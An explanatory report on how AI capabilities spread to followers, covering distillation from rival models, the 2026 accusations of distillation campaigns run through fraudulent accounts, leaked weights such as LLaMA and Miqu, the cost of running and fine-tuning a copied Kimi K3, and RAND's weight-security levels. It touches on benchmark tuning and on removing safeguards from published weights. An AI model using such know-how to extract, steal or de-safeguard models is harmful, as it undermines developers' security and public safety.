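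The compute gap may also be smaller than it looks because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded. If Kratsios is right, comparisons that count only chips in China leave out some of the chips used to train K3.

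Distillation alone could be enough, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly estimated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that lead (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). A 13-month lead is consistent with efficiency improving 13-fold a year while budgets stay fixed, and that rate is close to Epoch AI's best guess. But growing budgets or rented chips could also explain much of the difference.

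Developers with less compute may be further behind than their scores on public benchmarks indicate. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested this with PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, compared with 6 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark.

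Tuning models to public tests would produce this pattern, but PortBench may also be better at distinguishing strong models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but trailed it by 17 points on PortBench, so the choice of test can also change the order of American models. SPAR found that developers' own scores were about 5 points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both groups inflate their scores equally, the gap between them would hardly change.

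Leaders also hold models back. scaling01 thinks K3 seemed to catch up mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their best models private while the release rules were unclear. But the autumn releases don't suggest that they had been hiding much better models. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was only 5 points above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. A 5-point gain in five months is about the leaders' usual pace.

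A follower can also seem more efficient than it is when compared with a wasteful leader. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4. About half a year later, K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the ECI with roughly 1/86 of the compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 also beat Grok 4, with less than a seventh of its compute, so most of the difference comes from xAI's inefficiency.

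### Telling the explanations apart

There are more than enough explanations for a threefold advantage, and they have different consequences for policy. Restricting chip rentals would do little if distillation is the main explanation. If followers are mainly good at benchmarks, their lag on real work is longer than most measurements suggest.

K3's uneven results offer some evidence about how much distillation contributed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. Public American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would get few good examples. But Moonshot may have spent little effort on cyber tasks. Distillation also can't explain all of K3's abilities, because K3 matched Fable 5 at optimising kernels, including kernels for Moonshot's own network design.

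A better test began in the autumn, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If the lag grows to nine months, as Tom's Hardware expects, followers probably depended on American chips or models. But both restrictions came at about the same time, so a longer lag alone won't show which one mattered. Comparing developers affected by only one of them would help. DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei's chips but reportedly has trouble with the new limits on distillation.

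### Followers are not small actors

None of these lags applies to a small actor that trains its own model. Z.ai had a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Moonshot reportedly had about 20,000 chips from Alibaba alone, roughly 300 times as many as a university group with 64. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the group's budget stays fixed, the group will be about two and a half years behind Moonshot, on top of Moonshot's own lag behind the leaders. This estimate also assumes the group has Moonshot's data and methods.

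The lag is much shorter for a small actor that only wants to use a model, because it can download one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

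## What can be learned from another model's outputs

Many models small enough for a home computer learned some of their abilities from larger ones by distillation. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into smaller, faster ones called Gemini Flash. Distillation is controversial when a follower learns from a competitor's model rather than its own, and people disagree about how much of the leader's work the follower can acquire that way.

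### Learning from probabilities or from text

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They trained a small "student" model to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" computes. For example, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. From these probabilities the student learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, which it could not learn from an ordinary training text that shows only the next word, Canberra.

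Developers usually flatten these probabilities so that the small ones count for more. They raise each one to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With $T = 2$, the three cities get 70%, 22% and 7%. Training then minimises a penalty, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}} \parallel P_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

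The KL term measures how far the student's flattened probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The weight $\alpha$ is typically between 0.5 and 0.9, and $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal from flattened probabilities.

Outsiders can rarely train on a teacher's probabilities, because most frontier developers don't reveal them. They can usually only collect the teacher's answers, with its reasoning if that is visible, and fine-tune their own model on the text. This can still work well, because a written solution shows the student a whole sequence of steps. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried both methods with a mathematics model as the teacher. The student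 gained 56% of the teacher's special skill when trained on its full probabilities, and 96% when trained on text the teacher had generated. The probabilities covered only the prompts, which may explain the difference.

The reasoning seems to be the most useful part of another model's output to train on. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, and 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. After training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved 52–55%. Much of this gain may come simply from learning to write out the steps, since Meta reports nearly 78% for its own fine-tuned version of the same model. On harder competition problems, training on the reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

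*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a smaller effect on agents that carry out tasks on websites. A student completed 41.5% of the tasks after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. When the reasoning was cut off after 250 characters, the student completed 26.8% of the tasks, fewer than with no reasoning.

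### The cost of a million answers

A teacher model can replace people who would otherwise write training examples. An expert would need at least a day to write a 10,000-token solution, which is about 7,500 words. If the teacher's developer charges $50 per million output tokens, a solution of that length costs 50 cents, and a million of them cost $500,000. Fine-tuning a model of Kimi K3's size on all million solutions would take about 5,000 chip-hours at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, or $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

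A teacher model's outputs can also replace exploration. In reinforcement learning, a model must produce a good solution by chance before training can reinforce it. A 10,000-token attempt by a model of K3's size takes about $8.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, which costs 9 cents at 5% utilisation. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success.

| Model's success rate | Cost of one success by its own attempts | Price of one teacher answer |
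|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.19 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $0.94 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $9.40 | $0.50 |
| 0.1% | $94 | $0.50 |

Buying answers therefore saves money only on tasks where the model succeeds less than about a fifth of the time. At a 1% success rate, generating a million successes from the model's own attempts would cost $9.4 million. The table somewhat overstates the saving, because success rates rise during training, models also learn from failed attempts, and some of the teacher's answers are wrong. A follower can also use the teacher to create tasks or grade attempts, combining distillation with its own reinforcement learning.

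Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with distillation. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 55% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised this to 68% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger Qwen model instead raised it to 74% in 1,800 chip-hours. In this form of distillation, the smaller model writes its own attempts and the larger model's probabilities provide feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives a single score for the whole attempt. Outsiders can't use this form with a model that hides its probabilities.

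The saving comes from needing fewer updates. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that each update of this kind takes slightly more computation than a reinforcement learning update. The American company Thinking Machines has claimed a total saving of 50 to 100 times, but *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) notes that the company didn't report chip-hours separately for the two methods. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) gives figures that imply a similar saving. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 examples in a few hours with at most 16 chips, and says that reinforcement learning typically needs more than 64 chips for over two days.

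### Whether the skills carry over to new tasks

Early results were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models improved little unless the training data had covered similar tasks. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data hardly did.

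Imitation worked much better once teacher models wrote out long reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then solved 73% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same model. Weeks later, Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1* that they had trained another Qwen model of that size on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, partly because they also made it think for longer before answering.

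A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so *s1* probably brought out knowledge that Qwen already had. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence for this. In one study, ten examples with corrupted content improved reasoning substantially, so the student must have learned mainly from their form. But the survey also cites work in which models combined simple skills they had learned to solve harder problems they had never seen.

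The best studies of 2026 suggest that distilled skills carry over to new fields under good conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long, verified solutions and tested them in other fields. Performance there first fell, then recovered and improved with further training, so anyone who stopped early would have concluded that the skills didn't transfer. The models also became less safe as their reasoning improved, so the same training can give a small actor a more capable model with weaker safeguards against misuse.

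*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems. Imitation did about as well when it had as many examples as reinforcement learning had attempts. Large datasets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem, which a few thousand examples mostly miss. If this holds for frontier models, a follower would have to buy more examples to get broad ability than cheap projects like *s1* suggest.

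Other limits depend on the task and the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped on most tasks but did little for some logic puzzles, and that a stronger teacher didn't reliably fix this. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that student models pick up their teacher's reasoning patterns, and that how well they do on new problems varies with the teacher.

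All these student models started from a capable base model. The teacher's answers don't contain its weights, most of its factual knowledge, or the methods and experiments used to develop it. Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal an entire model. A follower would still have to do its own pretraining.

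### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation by outsiders. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

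| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Only Anthropic has the records behind these numbers, and no outsider has verified them. If the numbers are accurate, the volumes are large enough to be useful for training. DeepSeek trained its 2025 student models on only 800,000 examples, less than a quarter of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

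In July Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips, said the company had also distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that those four companies, as well as StepFun and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

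The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The advisory also notes that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of distilled data. That cost may have been small, since the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost $75,000 at 10,000 tokens each and $50 per million tokens. DeepSeek would have saved far more on research and on producing its own data.

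China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere use distillation and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Several AI researchers also objected to calling distillation theft, because a model's output isn't copyrighted.

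Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (quoted in Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fifteen days is too short to develop K3 from scratch, but fine-tuning it on a million answers would take about 15 minutes on the 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly had. The dates therefore don't rule out a late round of distillation from Fable, or distillation from earlier Claude models.

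### Why outsiders can't measure its share

Few people on either side claim that distillation played no part. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor. According to The Decoder, Michiel Bakker thinks distillation alone can't explain K3's results, which is compatible with it having made a large contribution.

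Anthropic says that the advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has reason to emphasize distillation, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, which look less effective if Chinese companies are catching up through their own inventions. Chinese companies have just as much reason to understate distillation's role.

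To measure the share, someone would have to train K3 again without the distilled data and compare the two models. That could cost as much as the original training run, and only Moonshot has the data. American companies can count the answers their models gave, but they can't see which ones Moonshot used for training or what it would have used instead. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work, such as engineers asking Claude for help with code.

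K3 itself provides only weak evidence of whether it was trained on another model's outputs. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text by Claude, but such text is also widespread on the internet. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak mathematics may be a sign of distillation, but distillation has worked well in mathematics. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which argues for stronger defences, concedes that benchmarks can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

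### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. It can do better if its developer keeps only the correct answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. With eight attempts at each problem, it will solve

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$$

of them at least once, provided the attempts are independent. A student trained on the successful attempts might then solve more than 30% at the first try. Its developer could also combine answers from several teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning, which isn't bound by what any teacher can do.

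Selecting correct answers requires a reliable way to check them, however, so it works better for code and mathematics than for business advice or choosing experiments. The teacher's developer can also select correct answers from its own model, and has more compute for it. Distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the teacher. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. As with copied methods, though, the leader keeps improving while the follower trains.

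A follower could overtake the leader in particular skills this way, as K3 perhaps did in some kinds of coding. To overtake the leader in general, it would need discoveries of its own. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

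### If the leaders restrict access

Kratsios expects abilities built on distillation to hold up less well as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He is probably right about future models, but followers keep the answers they have collected and the abilities they have already trained into their models. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation closes half of a 13-month lead, ending distillation would roughly double followers' lag, but only after leaders released new models that followers couldn't learn from.

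Leading developers can't easily stop distillation while selling answers to millions of customers. Toner warns that stricter detection will also flag legitimate users. The September advisory suggests secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without being told why. Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning is less drastic. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Keeping the best models private would work better, but developers would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

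Such restrictions would affect small actors later than Moonshot or DeepSeek. Small actors can use open-weight models as teachers, and because they run these models themselves, they can see the full probabilities and use the stronger form of distillation. A university group that used K3 as its teacher would not need Anthropic's permission, but it would be learning from a model already months behind.

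## What leaked or stolen weights give their holder

A copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can, so its holder doesn't need to train another model on the original's answers. The holder also pays nothing for pretraining, experiments or failed runs. That saves about $30 million on pretraining alone with Kimi K3, and probably hundreds of millions with a frontier model. The holder still has to pay for chips to run the model, and these have become more expensive to rent over the past year.

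### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

In March 2023 somebody posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and had taken Meta about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to pretrain. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so the leak gave unapproved users a head start of less than five months.

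In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It was a compressed copy of an older model from the French developer Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer the file, so the leak didn't require a break-in.

Neither model was the best of its time. No company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The "Mythos leak" of March 2026 exposed documents about Anthropic's Claude Mythos before its announcement, but not the model's weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, since a spy agency would keep a success secret and the victim might not notice the copying.

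A government can't get a leaked file back. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool for breaking into Windows computers that it had obtained from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many computers still lacked it. That June, Russian military hackers used the tool in an attack that caused about $10 billion in damage. The tool became less useful as more people installed the fix. A stolen model would lose its value more slowly, because defenders would have to protect themselves against everything it can do.

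### The bill for running Kimi K3

Because K3's weights are published, anyone can download them and measure what it takes to use a copy. When Moonshot announced K3, R&D World calculated that it should take up 1.4 terabytes, at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the small hosting company umans.ai. The difference comes partly from scaling factors, which are used to turn K3's 4-bit numbers back into usable weights.

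A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips is enough to run K3. The chips have to hold K3's whole weights file in memory. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 for working memory while the model runs. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected chips, but that advice is for companies serving many users.

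Rental prices are uncertain. The index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* put a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for the same week, without naming its index. The table uses both prices. Its H100 row is a rough estimate based on the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

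| Chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | $7.19 | $0.5 million |
| 8 B300 | $10.85 | $0.8 million |
| 32 H100 | $2.95 | $0.8 million |
| 16 B200 | $9.52 | $1.3 million |
| 64 B300 | $7.19 | $4.0 million |
| 64 B300 | $10.85 | $6.1 million |

A year earlier, when a B300 cost $4.55 an hour, renting 64 of them for a year would have cost $2.6 million. Older chips have also become more expensive to rent. Nvidia's Colette Kress said that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The cost of running a particular large model can therefore rise even as the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling.

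Eight B300s cost about $9,700 for a week at the lower price, so a criminal group could afford a short operation. A university could pay for a year if it valued the model enough.

Buying hardware makes sense for longer use or for someone who doesn't want a rental company involved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 "rack" sells for about $600,000 internationally. At that price, "rack" probably means an eight-chip server, which would cost the same to rent for about 14 months. In China, where buyers have to use the black market, the same equipment reportedly sold for $2.8 million, nearly five times as much. Export controls thus make the best hardware for running the model much more expensive there, although they can't stop anyone from copying the file.

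### How many tasks 64 chips can handle

A loaded copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, because the chips can use each weight for several tasks each time they fetch it from memory. In umans.ai's tests, one server with eight B300 chips handled 16 requests at a time, writing at least 32 tokens per second for each. Eight such servers (64 chips) would handle 128 requests.

The company did better with two servers, one processing prompts and the other generating answers, as in Moonshot's Mooncake system. They handled 64 requests at a time, which would come to 256 on 64 chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested K3 on longer agent work and served 32 simultaneous users with 16 chips of a related type, the same rate as 128 on 64. CoreWeave was advertising its own service, but its result is close to the others.

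Running a copy isn't necessarily cheaper than paying its developer. Each request in the umans.ai test had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The pair of servers completed 1.16 requests per second, so at $7.19 per chip-hour each one cost

$$\frac{16 \times \$7.19}{1.16 \times 3600} \approx 2.8 \text{ cents}$$

Moonshot charges about 4 cents for the same request, at its prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The holder of a copy therefore saves money only if it keeps the chips busy about 70% of the time, day and night, and few small actors have that much work.

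A company that owns its chips pays less than one that rents them. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens per second for each B300 on coding work, counting both input and output, and put the cost at 10 cents per million tokens. That implies about $2.20 per chip-hour, less than a third of the $7.19 rental price, which would bring the cost to 33 cents per million tokens.

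The largest developers can run far more agents than the holder of a copy. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 680,000 B300s if a B300 does the work of two and a half H100s. With a tenth of them, it could run between 136,000 and 272,000 agents at once on a model of K3's size, over a thousand times as many as someone with 64 chips. Even if this estimate is several times too high, the holder of a copy can't compete with OpenAI at work that benefits from huge numbers of agents, such as searching all widely used software for flaws, though attacking a single hospital doesn't require that many.

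### A published model is easier to run than a stolen one

K3's holders had a lot of help running the model. The day Moonshot published the weights, two free programs for running large models, vLLM and SGLang, already supported it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the program's developers had prepared. Most of K3's layers use a fixed-size summary as working memory instead of a record that grows with every token, so the developers had to redesign how vLLM saves and reuses earlier text. They also built on code that Moonshot had published, which an outside programmer soon made faster.

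With this software, umans.ai had K3 running within a day, without an agreement with Moonshot or any advance information. Its first setup, on 16 B200s, could handle only two agent tasks at a time and got stuck when given four or eight. Within a week the company had tried several other setups and opened a working service to the public. Its engineers already ran other large models, so a group without that experience would probably take longer.

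A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have none of this software. The names and sizes of the tables of numbers in the file would reveal much of the network's design, but the thief would have to work out the rest and write a program to run it. Small mistakes could ruin the results. K3's prompts, for example, must follow an exact format that marks which parts come from the user and which from a tool. But someone who copied the weights from a developer's systems might well find the code that runs them too, and it would be a much smaller download.

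Lacking the developer's other tools seems to matter less, at least for coding. Moonshot's model card for K3 reports a score of 67.5% on a programming benchmark with the company's own agent software and 67.3% with a simple program that anyone can download. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's agent software than with Moonshot's own. General tools helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, raising K3's score from 43.5% to 56.0%. However, a holder can connect a copied model to similar tools.

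### What private use adds

A developer that sells access to a model can read or log requests, close accounts, raise prices, or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can run the model themselves. When Moonshot ran short of chips and paused new subscriptions, people who had downloaded its K3 model could keep using it. A hospital might want its own copy to keep patients' records private, and a criminal group might want one so that nobody can see its requests. Holders can also change the model, and people have removed the safeguards from published weights.

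These advantages are the main reason to run a copy of a model that is also for sale. A stolen copy of a model that the developer keeps private also gives its holder abilities they can't get anywhere else, but only until someone publishes a model that is as good.

### How long a frozen copy stays useful

A copied model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft. The leading developers have recently gained about one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a copy of their best model would fall about ten points behind them in ten months, which is roughly the gap between K3 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

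A stolen model's lead over open-weight models could run out within months. Open-weight models have mostly trailed the frontier by four to eight months, so a thief who took a new frontier model on its release day and spent two months getting it to run would have two to six months before others could download something equally good. Stealing it before release would add the time the developer spends testing it internally. These figures are averages for general ability, and the stolen model would stay ahead for longer at skills in which open-weight models are weak, such as attacking browsers, where K3 is weak.

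A frozen copy is less of a problem for people who use published weights, because they can download the next version. Spheron, another cloud company, reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a file of the same size and also runs on eight B300s, so a holder of K3 who already had that hardware could switch without buying anything. A thief would have to break in again, probably after the developer had discovered the first theft and improved its security.

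A few months' advantage can still help a follower a lot. It couldn't openly sell access to a stolen model, but it could privately train its own models on the stolen model's answers, with no limit on their number and with the full output probabilities that closed developers hide. Some of the gains would carry over to its own next model. A small actor that doesn't train large models would benefit much less.

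### Further training on a copy

Holders can also train the copied model itself. The cheapest way leaves the original weights alone and adds small corrections to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A table in K3 with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns has 51 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they have only 229,000 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many, and training changes only those. This needs little more memory than running the model. It works well for adapting a model to a company's documents or a particular style of programming, but it gives the holder less room to teach K3 something very different from what it already knows.

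Retraining all the weights takes much more hardware. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store a precise copy of each weight, the latest proposed change to it and a running record of earlier changes. For K3 that is 45 terabytes, which would fill about 160 B300s. Renting those chips would cost roughly $1,150 an hour at the lower price, so a well-funded start-up could afford a run of a few hours or days.

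K3's file contains only the 4-bit weights, and most changes made in fine-tuning are too small to register in 4 bits. Before fine-tuning the model, the holder has to convert the weights to a finer format, which doesn't restore the precision that Moonshot's own copy may have had. Users converted Miqu, which had also leaked in compressed form, and then produced several modified versions.

Keeping up with the frontier would take a holder much more effort. Training K3 on another 15 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did to turn K2 into K2.5, would take about 7.5 million H100-hours and cost $22 million at November's price of $2.95 per H100-hour. The holder would also need the data, the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and people who know how to use them, none of which come with the weights.

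### Who could steal frontier weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before, and they gave a rough size for the kind of operation each should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
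|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable spy agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

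A state that wants a frontier model could try to steal one with a $10 million SL4 operation, which would cost 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Even a billion-dollar operation would cost less than developing the model, though the state would get only one version of it.

At the highest level, a developer has to expect several kinds of attack at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes hackers attacking the network while spies recruit employees, logistics experts tamper with hardware before delivery, and other specialists study a building's power use for clues about the model. To defend against all this, the developer would have to check every supplier and disconnect the most sensitive computers from outside networks. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most employees could work normally because they don't need direct access to a frontier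 model's full weights.

A company that sells its model's answers can't keep the model offline, however. Nevo said there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers have recovered a small fraction of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, but this is far from a practical way to copy a whole model.

The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take three and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 14 days at 10 megabits and almost five months at one megabit. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to only about 40 gigabytes, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still serve customers. Such limits slow theft over a network but don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

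Leading developers don't publish enough for outsiders to assign them a security level. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 controls in place, including limits on outgoing data. The new standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations don't show what level Google has achieved. Both companies may have improved their security since, but no leading developer appears to claim SL5.

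If that is right, a criminal gang probably can't steal a frontier model today, while a major intelligence service that made it a priority probably could. But an intelligence service has little reason to publish what it steals, so a small actor would be more likely to benefit from a leak by a careless customer, as with Miqu, or by an insider who wanted everyone to have the model.

### More developers, more targets

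People who expect AI to spread by default argue that cheaper training gives thieves more targets. As an example, they imagine a start-up in 2035 that raises $110 million to train a model with an expert's knowledge of biology. The start-up follows the law and hires security consultants, but it doesn't want to spend months moving to its own isolated data centre. Hackers trick an executive into giving away a password, copy the weights and sell them. After several resales, a buyer publishes them.

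The arithmetic supports them. If each of $n$ companies has a chance $p$ of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% for five companies and 87% for a hundred. The formula assumes that the thefts are independent, which could be wrong if all the companies use software with the same flaw. But small companies tend to have weaker security than OpenAI or Google, so 2% may be too low for them.

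But many of these extra targets would have little worth stealing. Even if methods improve tenfold a year, a start-up with $5 million would have to wait two years to train a model as good as today's $500 million one, and by then an equally good general model would probably have been available to download for more than a year. A start-up's model is worth stealing only if it can do something that no published model can.

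The argument is stronger in two situations. The first is when the model is specialised, like the imagined start-up's. Its developer may have trained it on private laboratory data, so published general models could lag well behind it in that field, and it might be what an attacker wanted. The second would arise if governments persuaded developers to stop publishing their most capable models. The number of companies able to train such models would then matter a great deal, because theft would be the easiest way for a small actor to get one.

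The number of targets also depends on how many other companies keep copies of the weights. To run K3 on CoreWeave's chips, a customer first uploads the weights to CoreWeave's storage. This is harmless for a published model, but a developer that keeps its weights secret and rents chips from several cloud companies has to trust each one's security.

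## What a delay means for proliferation

Security, secrecy and export controls can probably delay the spread of an AI capability by months or a few years. The value of this delay depends on whether the capability is dangerous only in the best model or in any model above a certain level, and on what defenders do with the time.

### Contests and thresholds

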